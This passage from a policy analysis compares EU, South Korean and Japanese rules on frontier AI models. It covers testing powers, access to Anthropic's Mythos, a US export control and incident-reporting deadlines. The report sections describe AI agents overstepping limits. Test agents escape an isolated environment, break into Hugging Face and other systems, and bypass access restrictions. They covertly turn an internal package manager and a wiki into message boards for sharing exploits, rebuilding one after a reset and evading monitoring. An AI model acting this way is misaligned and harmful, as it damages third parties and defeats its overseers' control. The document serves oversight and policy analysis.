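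OpenAI appointed a Korean representative in spring 2026 under the Personal Information Protection Act. The e-commerce law will also require one from 21 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (2026). Neither appointment covers safety results under the AI Basic Act, which has its own representative requirement, so reports that OpenAI "has a Korean representative" can be misleading.

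No company appears to have filed such results or said publicly that Article 32 applies to it. Doing either would contradict the ministry's view that the article covers no existing model. Anthropic has appointed a representative, but this doesn't imply that the article applies to it, because the conditions for appointing one concern revenue and users, not dangerous capabilities.

### Do the most capable developers accept the most?

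Anthropic is the only developer that has signed the EU code, filed a Hiroshima report and appointed a Korean representative. Google will also have done all three if the ministry accepts its application. Meta and the Chinese laboratories have done none.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build models at or near the frontier, have all signed the full EU code and taken part in Hiroshima reporting. Among other developers, acceptance does not track capability. Mistral has signed the full code, while the developers of the Chinese models that outrank its Large 4 have accepted none of the rules. xAI has accepted only one chapter of the code, although its Grok models are among the clearest candidates for Korea's frontier duties, based on published estimates of training compute.

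Commercial interests probably explain more of the pattern. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell AI to large European businesses, which want suppliers with few legal problems. Companies that publish their models' weights have more to fear from the safety chapter. Mistral publishes weights but still signed, perhaps because a French company could not easily avoid the Commission's attention.

Acceptance is also a poor guide to the quality of a company's safety work, at least in the judgement of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. In the institute's July 2026 index, as reported by Seoul Shinmun, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Mistral came last although it had signed the whole code, while Meta, which had signed none of it, scored higher. The grades reflect the institute's own priorities, and Mistral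 had not yet released Large 4, so the code's safety chapter may not have applied to any of its models. Even so, customers had little reason to treat a signature as proof of strong safety practices.

### OpenAI's framework and its conduct in 2026

OpenAI has signed the full EU code and published its Preparedness Framework, which outsiders can compare with what the company did. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the High level in one of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

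Some of OpenAI's conduct fits this framework well. It publicly rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, although a lower rating would have been more convenient. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Outsiders still can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI made that judgement itself.

The worst failures involved risks that OpenAI's framework treats less strictly. OpenAI lists undermining safeguards and acting autonomously over long periods as "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical levels. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's agents also bypassed access restrictions on government websites to collect public data, and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside sites, according to a September column in Seoul Shinmun. OpenAI took about three months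 to inform the Australian government of the incident that concerned it.

The EU code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control and define measurable levels for it. OpenAI may have done so in the version of its framework that it sent to the AI Office, but its public framework doesn't show this. The incidents don't prove a breach of the code either, since a developer can assess a risk properly and still have an accident, but they do show that signing the code was weak evidence that OpenAI could contain its own test agents.

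A company can also change its framework after receiving credit for adopting it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In July, the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had promised to stop. Anthropic has accepted more of the rules than any other developer, but it dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with what it promised at Seoul.

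No authority was responsible for enforcing the Seoul commitments, so a company could revise its framework without justifying the change to anyone. A signatory to the EU code must at least record its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office.

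## Government authority to test models before release

A developer's framework and reports show an authority what the developer tested and chose to write down. A government that wants to check a frontier model before the public can use it could rely on four arrangements:

- a licence that the developer must obtain before release
- a power to compel access, so that officials or their experts can run their own tests
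- a right to see the results of the developer's tests
- an agreement in which the developer lets officials test the model

None of the three regimes requires a licence to release a model. The closest equivalent in EU law is the conformity assessment, a check that providers of high-risk systems must complete before selling them, sometimes with an outside body, but it doesn't apply to general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk but can release it without waiting for an answer. Under Article 30 of the Korean Act, operators should try to have high-impact AI certified in advance, but certification isn't a condition of release. Japan's Act doesn't require approval for any model.

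| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | No | No | No |
| Power to compel access for testing | Yes, but usually only once the model is on the market | Not expressly; officials can investigate a suspected breach | No |
| Right to the developer's results | Yes | Yes, for systems under Article 32 | No |
| Testing by agreement | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act

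The Commission will normally start by requesting documents. Article 91 (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*) lets it demand the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, including their test results, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Before requesting information, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August 2026.

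The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text, lets the AI Office test the model itself to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also test an upper-tier model to investigate its systemic risks, without having to show that the documents were inadequate. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

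A qualified alert from the Scientific Panel is one possible reason for an investigation. Under Article 90, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the upper tier. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers.

The European Commission doesn't appear to have announced any qualified alerts. Its account of the scientific panel's 23 November 2026 meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. According to the account, the panel contributed questions to information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents.

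To test a model, the European Commission sends the provider a request that states the purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would be of little use, because a model's abilities are in its weights. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 are much more specific and let it demand the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have.

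A tester who has the model's weights can remove its refusals and find out what information it can provide. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could learn the questions and train the model to pass next time.

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, whom it can choose from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert has shared staff, ownership or resources with a developer, or had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert who isn't independent or qualified.

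These rules will be awkward to apply because many of the best testers work closely with developers. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists the panel's 60 members, who include Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. Both organisations have tested models with the developers' cooperation. The rules don't automatically exclude people with such ties, but a provider facing a damaging result would have an obvious reason to object to their involvement.

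For AI systems such as ChatGPT, which a developer builds on its own model, the AI Office can also inspect the provider's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, don't mention inspections of premises, so officials may have more ways to investigate a chatbot than the model it runs on.

### Can the Commission test a model "before release"?

The Commission normally cannot evaluate a wholly new model that the developer is still testing. Article 92 applies to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu prints beside it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. On 3 August 2026, the day after the enforcement powers began, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission "can evaluate models before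 release", but Article 92 does not state this.

The procedural rules allow the Commission, in urgent cases, to prevent a model "from being made available on the market". This wording doesn't by itself show that the Commission has authority over models before release, because "making available" in EU law covers every supply of a product, including those after the first, so it also applies to a model already on sale. The Commission must also find an apparent infringement before it can order such a measure, and its procedural rules can't widen the Act's definition.

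The European Commission can test some models before the public can use them, such as a new version from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market. Supplying a model to a few selected European businesses may also place it on the market, which would let the Commission test it before general release. This matters because developers now often release their most dangerous models in stages.

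The Commission would need the provider's voluntary cooperation to test a model from a new training run that no customer has yet. It may learn of the model months before release from the provider's notification, and a company that expects to deal with the same officials after launch has some reason to cooperate.

### What the Korean authorities may do

The Korean AISI is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. It can design a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons as part of its research tasks under Article 12 of the Korean Act, but the article doesn't entitle it to run that test on anyone's model.

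In practice, the institute can test a model only if the developer agrees or anyone can use the model. In December 2025, the ministry announced that the institute and TTA, a Korean standards body, had tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The institute's agreement with OpenAI isn't known to include access to unreleased models.

Under Article 40, MSIT can demand relevant materials and send officials to investigate if it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, including those in Article 32, or receives a report of one. The officials can enter the operator's offices and examine documents and other objects. The ministry could argue that "materials" include a model's weights or an account with unfiltered access.

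But this power is for establishing whether a company broke the rules, and it isn't well suited to finding out what a model can do. Most frontier developers' servers are also outside Korea, where the ministry's officials can't simply enter the premises. The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), so a large company could refuse at little cost.

The need for a suspected breach is a more basic problem, because the ministry can hardly suspect anyone of breaching Article 32 while it believes that the article applies to no existing model. As long as it believes this, it also will not get developers' own test results, since only operators covered by Article 32 have to submit them.

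ITIF's proposal to authorise the Korean AISI to evaluate deployed systems would solve only part of this. The institute would get a clear mandate, which might help it obtain staff and money. It can already question a chatbot through an ordinary account, but that doesn't give it access to the model without its safeguards, or permission to run tests that the developer's terms of use forbid. The amendment would need to require developers to cooperate and, to allow testing before release, cover systems that have not yet been deployed.

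### The Japanese AISI

Japan's AI Safety Institute has no legal right to access a developer's models or test results. The government set it up inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, more than a year before parliament passed the AI Promotion Act.

The Japanese AISI has concentrated on work that doesn't require such a right. It has published guides and an open-source tool that puts sets of test questions to a model and scores the answers. In a joint exercise published in June 2025, institutes from several countries, including Japan and Korea, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. They needed no permission because anyone can download the models. Such tests can show whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Japanese, but they don't give the institute early knowledge of the most capable models.

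Japan's AI Safety Institute relies on agreements with developers to test models before release. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on evaluation methods. The memorandum may make tests easier to arrange, but there is no public sign that it obliges Anthropic to supply models before release.

The institute's staff is planned to double as a first step towards around 200, roughly the size of Britain's AI Security Institute. Expanding it is reasonable even if it gets no new powers. The British institute can't compel access either, but it has tested many frontier models before release, largely because developers find its expertise useful.

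### Who obtained Mythos, and how

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, mostly American, so they could repair their software first. Other governments soon wanted to join the programme, called Project Glasswing.

For weeks, the Commission asked Anthropic for access to its cyber model, Mythos, without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed".

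Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to request Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Four days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. This was still only an offer, and the two sides had yet to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On 10 September, Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had granted ENISA access to Mythos 5, a later version. The agency also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

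In South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) reported that the director of the Korean AISI attended a meeting between the science ministry and Anthropic in May. The ministry asked Anthropic to share information on vulnerabilities and was considering joining Glasswing, with the AISI at the centre of the effort. On 3 June, however, the ministry said that a different body, the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), had secured access to Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.

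Japan got access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US government. On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks (Jiji Press, *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, 2026). By 2 June, Anthropic had given access to about 150 more organisations, including the Japanese government and several financial institutions (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026). Neither report mentions the Japanese AISI.

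Anthropic appears to have granted all of this access by agreement. The EU had no power to compel access until 2 August, and the Commission attributed ENISA's access in September to discussions with the company. The prospect of an order may have made Anthropic more willing, but Korea and Japan gained access in June without any comparable power.

ENISA and KISA defend computer networks and don't regulate models. They can use Mythos to look for flaws in hospital or bank software without learning how it behaves when nobody is watching or whether it could help with a biological weapon. These agreements therefore don't show that three governments have tested the safety of Mythos.

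Even if Article 92 had been enforceable in April, it might not have helped the Commission. As long as Anthropic supplied Mythos only to organisations outside the EU, it could have argued that the model wasn't on the EU market. That argument would have failed once Anthropic supplied the model to a European business.

### The export control of June 2026

On 12 June the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos or Fable models.

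Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, which the company had just released to the public. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that this stopped the Korean government and companies from participating in the project less than two weeks after KISA was admitted. On 14 June the ministry could say only that it was investigating the facts.

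The US government first allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted organisations, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. It then withdrew the export control entirely on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). It isn't clear how much the control delayed ENISA's access, since the agency was still negotiating its terms of access when the control began.

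For those 18 days, Europeans, Koreans and Japanese effectively needed a licence from an American authority to use the models. This requirement could also have prevented Anthropic from complying with an order under Article 92. If the Commission had already had its powers and had ordered Anthropic on 15 June to provide Mythos 5 within ten days, even an API account for an official in Brussels would have required an American licence. The Commission could perhaps have fined Anthropic for refusing, but it still wouldn't have had access to the model.

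The episode made governments and legislators more anxious about relying on American models. Park Chan-kyong reported in July 2026, in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, that fears over access had accelerated Seoul's plans for its own cybersecurity model. Members of the European Parliament raised Europe's dependence at a hearing with Anthropic on 14 July, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. A government could test a domestic model more easily, but the tests would reveal little about the dangers of a more capable American one.

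### Compelled and agreed access

The main advantage of an agreement is that testing can start before release. In the weeks before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It named no EU, Korean or Japanese authority among the testers. Under Article 92, the Commission has no comparable opportunity to test a wholly new model before release.

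But a developer can also exclude a tester. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, excluded the British institute from pre-release testing of one of its models. Whatever Anthropic's reason, an institute that depends on invitations has to consider whether a harsh report will lose it the next one. This is less of a concern for an authority that can compel access.

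Agreements can also give outside evaluators very deep access. On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They have company hardware and a workspace, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. People inside a company for months can notice problems that a week of testing would miss, such as staff ignoring warnings from a monitoring system.

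The AI Office is interested in embedded evaluations, in which independent outsiders get employee-like access over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a workshop on them in January 2027. The procedural rules already let the Commission demand employee-level access to a model, but they don't clearly let it place evaluators inside a company to watch the next model being developed. It may need the company's consent for that.

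Confidentiality is a problem under both arrangements. A developer may fear that a government will leak its secrets, or that spies will steal the weights from a less secure government computer. The Commission's rules help by requiring appointed experts to keep information secret and maintain security protocols, but a developer has less freedom to choose the safest setup than it would under a contract. Testing on the developer's own computers reduces the risk of theft but makes it easier for the developer to watch the tests, so the Commission's power to have logging switched off is valuable.

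Neither arrangement is much use without skilled testers. The Commission can call on a panel with considerable expertise, while Japan is still building its institute. Developers also have more reason to agree to testing when the testers are skilled enough to find serious flaws before attackers do. A developer may still refuse if it fears the results will delay its launch, and testing the model before release would then require a power to compel access.

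## Reporting serious incidents

If no authority can test a model before release, officials may first learn that it is dangerous when something goes wrong. How soon they learn depends on how the law defines an incident, who must report it and how quickly.

### Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer tests an agent on a simulated hospital network, and the agent finds a way to switch off the ventilators. The developer has found a dangerous capability, but nothing has happened outside the test. If the agent gets into a real hospital network and an engineer cuts it off before it does any damage, that is a near miss. If it switches off the ventilators and a patient dies, that is a serious incident.

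The AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance on reporting. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
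- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU code, an event counts as a serious incident only if the harm has occurred. The code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Signatories don't have to report a near miss by itself, but they must mention any related near misses when they report a later incident. They should use the Model Report to disclose a dangerous capability found in testing.

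Korea's draft safety notice also requires actual harm before an event counts as a "safety incident". A capability found in testing is a risk, which the company must assess and include in the results it submits. Japan's Act doesn't define an incident.

Researchers often use a wider definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, so the near miss at the hospital would count.

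### The EU's duty and the code's deadlines

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, the provider must also inform national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days.

Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which is easily confused with the one for frontier models. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 covers only Article 73, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes, so it doesn't clarify when a frontier developer has to report.

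The deadlines for signatories are in the EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025):

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
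| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from the day the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The code allows delays only in exceptional circumstances. If an incident fits several rows, the shortest deadline applies in practice. For example, a company would have two days to report a cyberattack that permanently wrecked a hospital's systems and killed a patient. If the hospital restored its systems the next morning, the disruption might not be "irreversible", and the company would then have five days.

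A company has longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. The likely reason is that an attack can spread and stolen model weights can reach more people every day, so early notice gives the authorities more chance to limit the damage.

The five-day deadline applies to cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't mention. If a thief copied a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The Commission could reply that the theft was serious harm to property. A signatory would find it harder to deny that a serious incident had occurred, because it has promised to report such thefts.

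The initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also state what the company is doing in response and what it recommends the authorities do. The root cause analysis can follow later, and must describe the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

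The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means repairing the harm where possible and dealing with the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The code doesn't limit how long an incident may stay unresolved, so a final report could arrive a year or more after the event. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

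The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that fears a fine may prefer to argue that an event wasn't serious enough to report.

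The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Nobody has to publish them. The Commission has confirmed receiving some reports but doesn't appear to have released any, so the public depends on what companies, victims and journalists disclose.

### Korea and Japan

Article 32 of the Korean Act requires operators to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but doesn't expressly require them to report individual incidents. The draft notice would add that duty and set a 24-hour deadline for a first report. Until the ministry finalises the notice, no binding rule under the Act sets a deadline for frontier developers to report incidents. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Korea would join them once the notice takes effect.

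Twenty-four hours is shorter than any deadline in the EU code. A company often knows very little after one day, so the rule will work only if the first report can be brief and details can follow. The Act lets the ministry specify how operators carry out their duties and submit results, but a company could argue that an urgent report on one event is a new duty that the National Assembly never created. The ministry could reasonably answer that reporting is part of responding to an incident.

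South Korea's network law already requires online services to report intrusions into their systems within 24 hours of learning of them. This helps officials find out about an attack, but the victim has to report it and may not know that an AI was responsible or who built the AI.

Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government studies cases of harm and offers guidance, but the article doesn't require developers to report cases. Officials may therefore have to learn of them from press reports or complaints. They can ask the developer for information, but the developer can decline.

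The Hiroshima code calls on developers to document incidents after release and to work towards sharing information about them with governments, researchers and other companies. It doesn't define an incident, name an authority to receive reports or set a deadline. Japan's privacy law requires businesses to report serious leaks of personal data, but the duty falls mostly on the organisation that lost the data.

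### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released. According to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk actions to measure the models' full cyber capabilities. OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, but the agents still reached the internet.

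The attack took place on 11–13 July, although Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates its start to 9 July. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose AI was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident on 26 August.

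OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received a notification. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said the company had informed the Commission before going public, which means by 21 July.

OpenAI's notification met the code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from OpenAI's finding on 20 July, the initial report was due by 25 July. Even if OpenAI had reason to suspect its own agents as soon as Hugging Face published its disclosure, the deadline would have been 21 July. But the Commission didn't release the notification, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained everything the code requires in an initial report.

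The table shows what each regime required as events unfolded. The EU column assumes that Article 55 covered the incident and that OpenAI sent its initial report on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | No report due until OpenAI knows or reasonably suspects its model's involvement | No report due | No report due |
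| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Report due by 21 July if OpenAI already suspects its agents | No report due | No report due |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | Report due by 25 July | No report due; a 24-hour rule would have meant 21 July | Voluntary sharing of information |
| 21 July | OpenAI goes public | Announcement not required | Announcement not required | Announcement not required, but in line with the Hiroshima code |
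| 18 August | Four weeks after the initial report | Update due if the incident is unresolved | No report due | No report due |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | Publication not required | Publication not required | Publication not required, but in line with the Hiroshima code |

In Korea, the ministry believed that Article 32 didn't apply to any existing model, and the safety notice wasn't in force. If the notice had been in force, OpenAI might still have argued that breaking into an American company didn't harm anyone's life, safety or fundamental rights in Korea. The ministry would have needed evidence of such harm, for example that Korean users' private data was at risk. In Japan, the government could have asked OpenAI for an explanation at any point after 21 July, but OpenAI could have refused.

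### Did EU law require OpenAI to report?

OpenAI reported the incident, but it may not have been required to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release and Article 55 applies only to models on the market. On his reading, an incident involving an unreleased model in an internal test has no clear reporting channel.

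His argument would be stronger if the unreleased model had acted alone. DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. The Act's definition also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. OpenAI could reply that the internal model was chiefly responsible, but the code's only test is whether a signatory's model was directly or indirectly involved.

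The more difficult case is the escape of a model that nobody outside the company has used. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the Act's exclusion for research and testing applies to a model that escapes a closed test. According to Stegmüller, a Commission official holds that the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

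Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This seems right, because OpenAI's duty to report depended largely on its having tested a released model alongside the new one, which made no difference to Hugging Face. If a later test used only an unreleased model, the same damage might not have to be reported.

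### Incidents that outsiders found first

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a dormant German website for developers, as a message board. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that independent researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The agents stored results, exchanged links and answers, and sometimes tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site.

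On 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman's confirmation that a report exists is better evidence than the article. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI didn't file a report until the researchers had exposed the incident, but the article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

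Euractiv reported mainly on RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and apparently tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempt. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal incident report.

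OpenAI may not have had to report either case. The Next Web observes that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm in the wiki incident, and the code has no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour without harm. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets its reporting duty narrowly. But if OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, it isn't clear why it treated RubyGems differently, since an attempt to exploit a security flaw seems at least as serious as taking over a disused website.

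In all three incidents, people outside OpenAI found the activity first or made it public first. This shows a weakness in deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident, because a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report problems to them. A signatory that ignored public evidence for a month could be in breach even if it hadn't confirmed that its model was involved.

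### Medicare and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI agents gained access to a site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until September. Under the EU code, the delay would be a breach only if the event was a serious incident and OpenAI had known about it for longer than the reporting deadline. Article 3(49) doesn't limit serious incidents to the EU, so the intrusion's location wouldn't by itself excuse the delay. However, collecting public information from a government site might not count as serious harm, even if the agent bypassed a restriction to get it. Under Korea's draft notice, a company would have to decide the same question within 24 hours.

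Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic, like OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, told the Commission before it told the public. At least three months passed between the first of these tests and the announcement. Without knowing when Anthropic discovered the break-ins, we can't tell whether it reported them late, but its monitoring didn't give the victims or the authorities a prompt warning.

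### Should developers have to report near misses?

OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Küsters, agents in supposedly separate test runs had turned an internal package manager, a program that distributes software within the company, into a shared message board where they passed on working exploits. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for roughly two months, until staff found the board because of an unrelated outage. They reset it and fixed the flaws that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The sharing of exploits eventually led to the break-in.

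None of the three regimes clearly required a report when OpenAI found the board, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside. A duty to report near misses might have given the AI Office some notice. That notice might not have prevented the attack, since even a five-day deadline could have been too long and officials might not have known what to ask OpenAI to do. But it could have allowed other developers to check their own test environments for the same problem.

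The main objection to making developers report every attempt is that there would be too many reports. Agents constantly try things that don't work, and a test designed to provoke bad behaviour will produce a great deal of it. Officials could miss the few attempts that mattered, and companies might test less to avoid the paperwork. A narrower rule could cover cases in which a model gets out of its test environment, or resumes dangerous behaviour after the developer thought it had fixed the cause. OpenAI would have had to report the rebuilt message board under that rule, but not every failed exploit.

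Küsters compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to use the EU code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to explain how developers should report serious incidents that happen during testing. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also argues that the Hugging Face case shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

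In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. This could reveal some near misses that the law doesn't cover. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it, and other developers don't have to follow it.

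## Powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

If its own tests or an incident show that a model is dangerous, the European Commission can act to stop people using it, but it has this power only over the model's provider. South Korea's science ministry can order a company to stop breaking the law, which is not quite the same as being able to stop the use of a dangerous model. The Japanese government can only give advice.

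### What the words mean for a model

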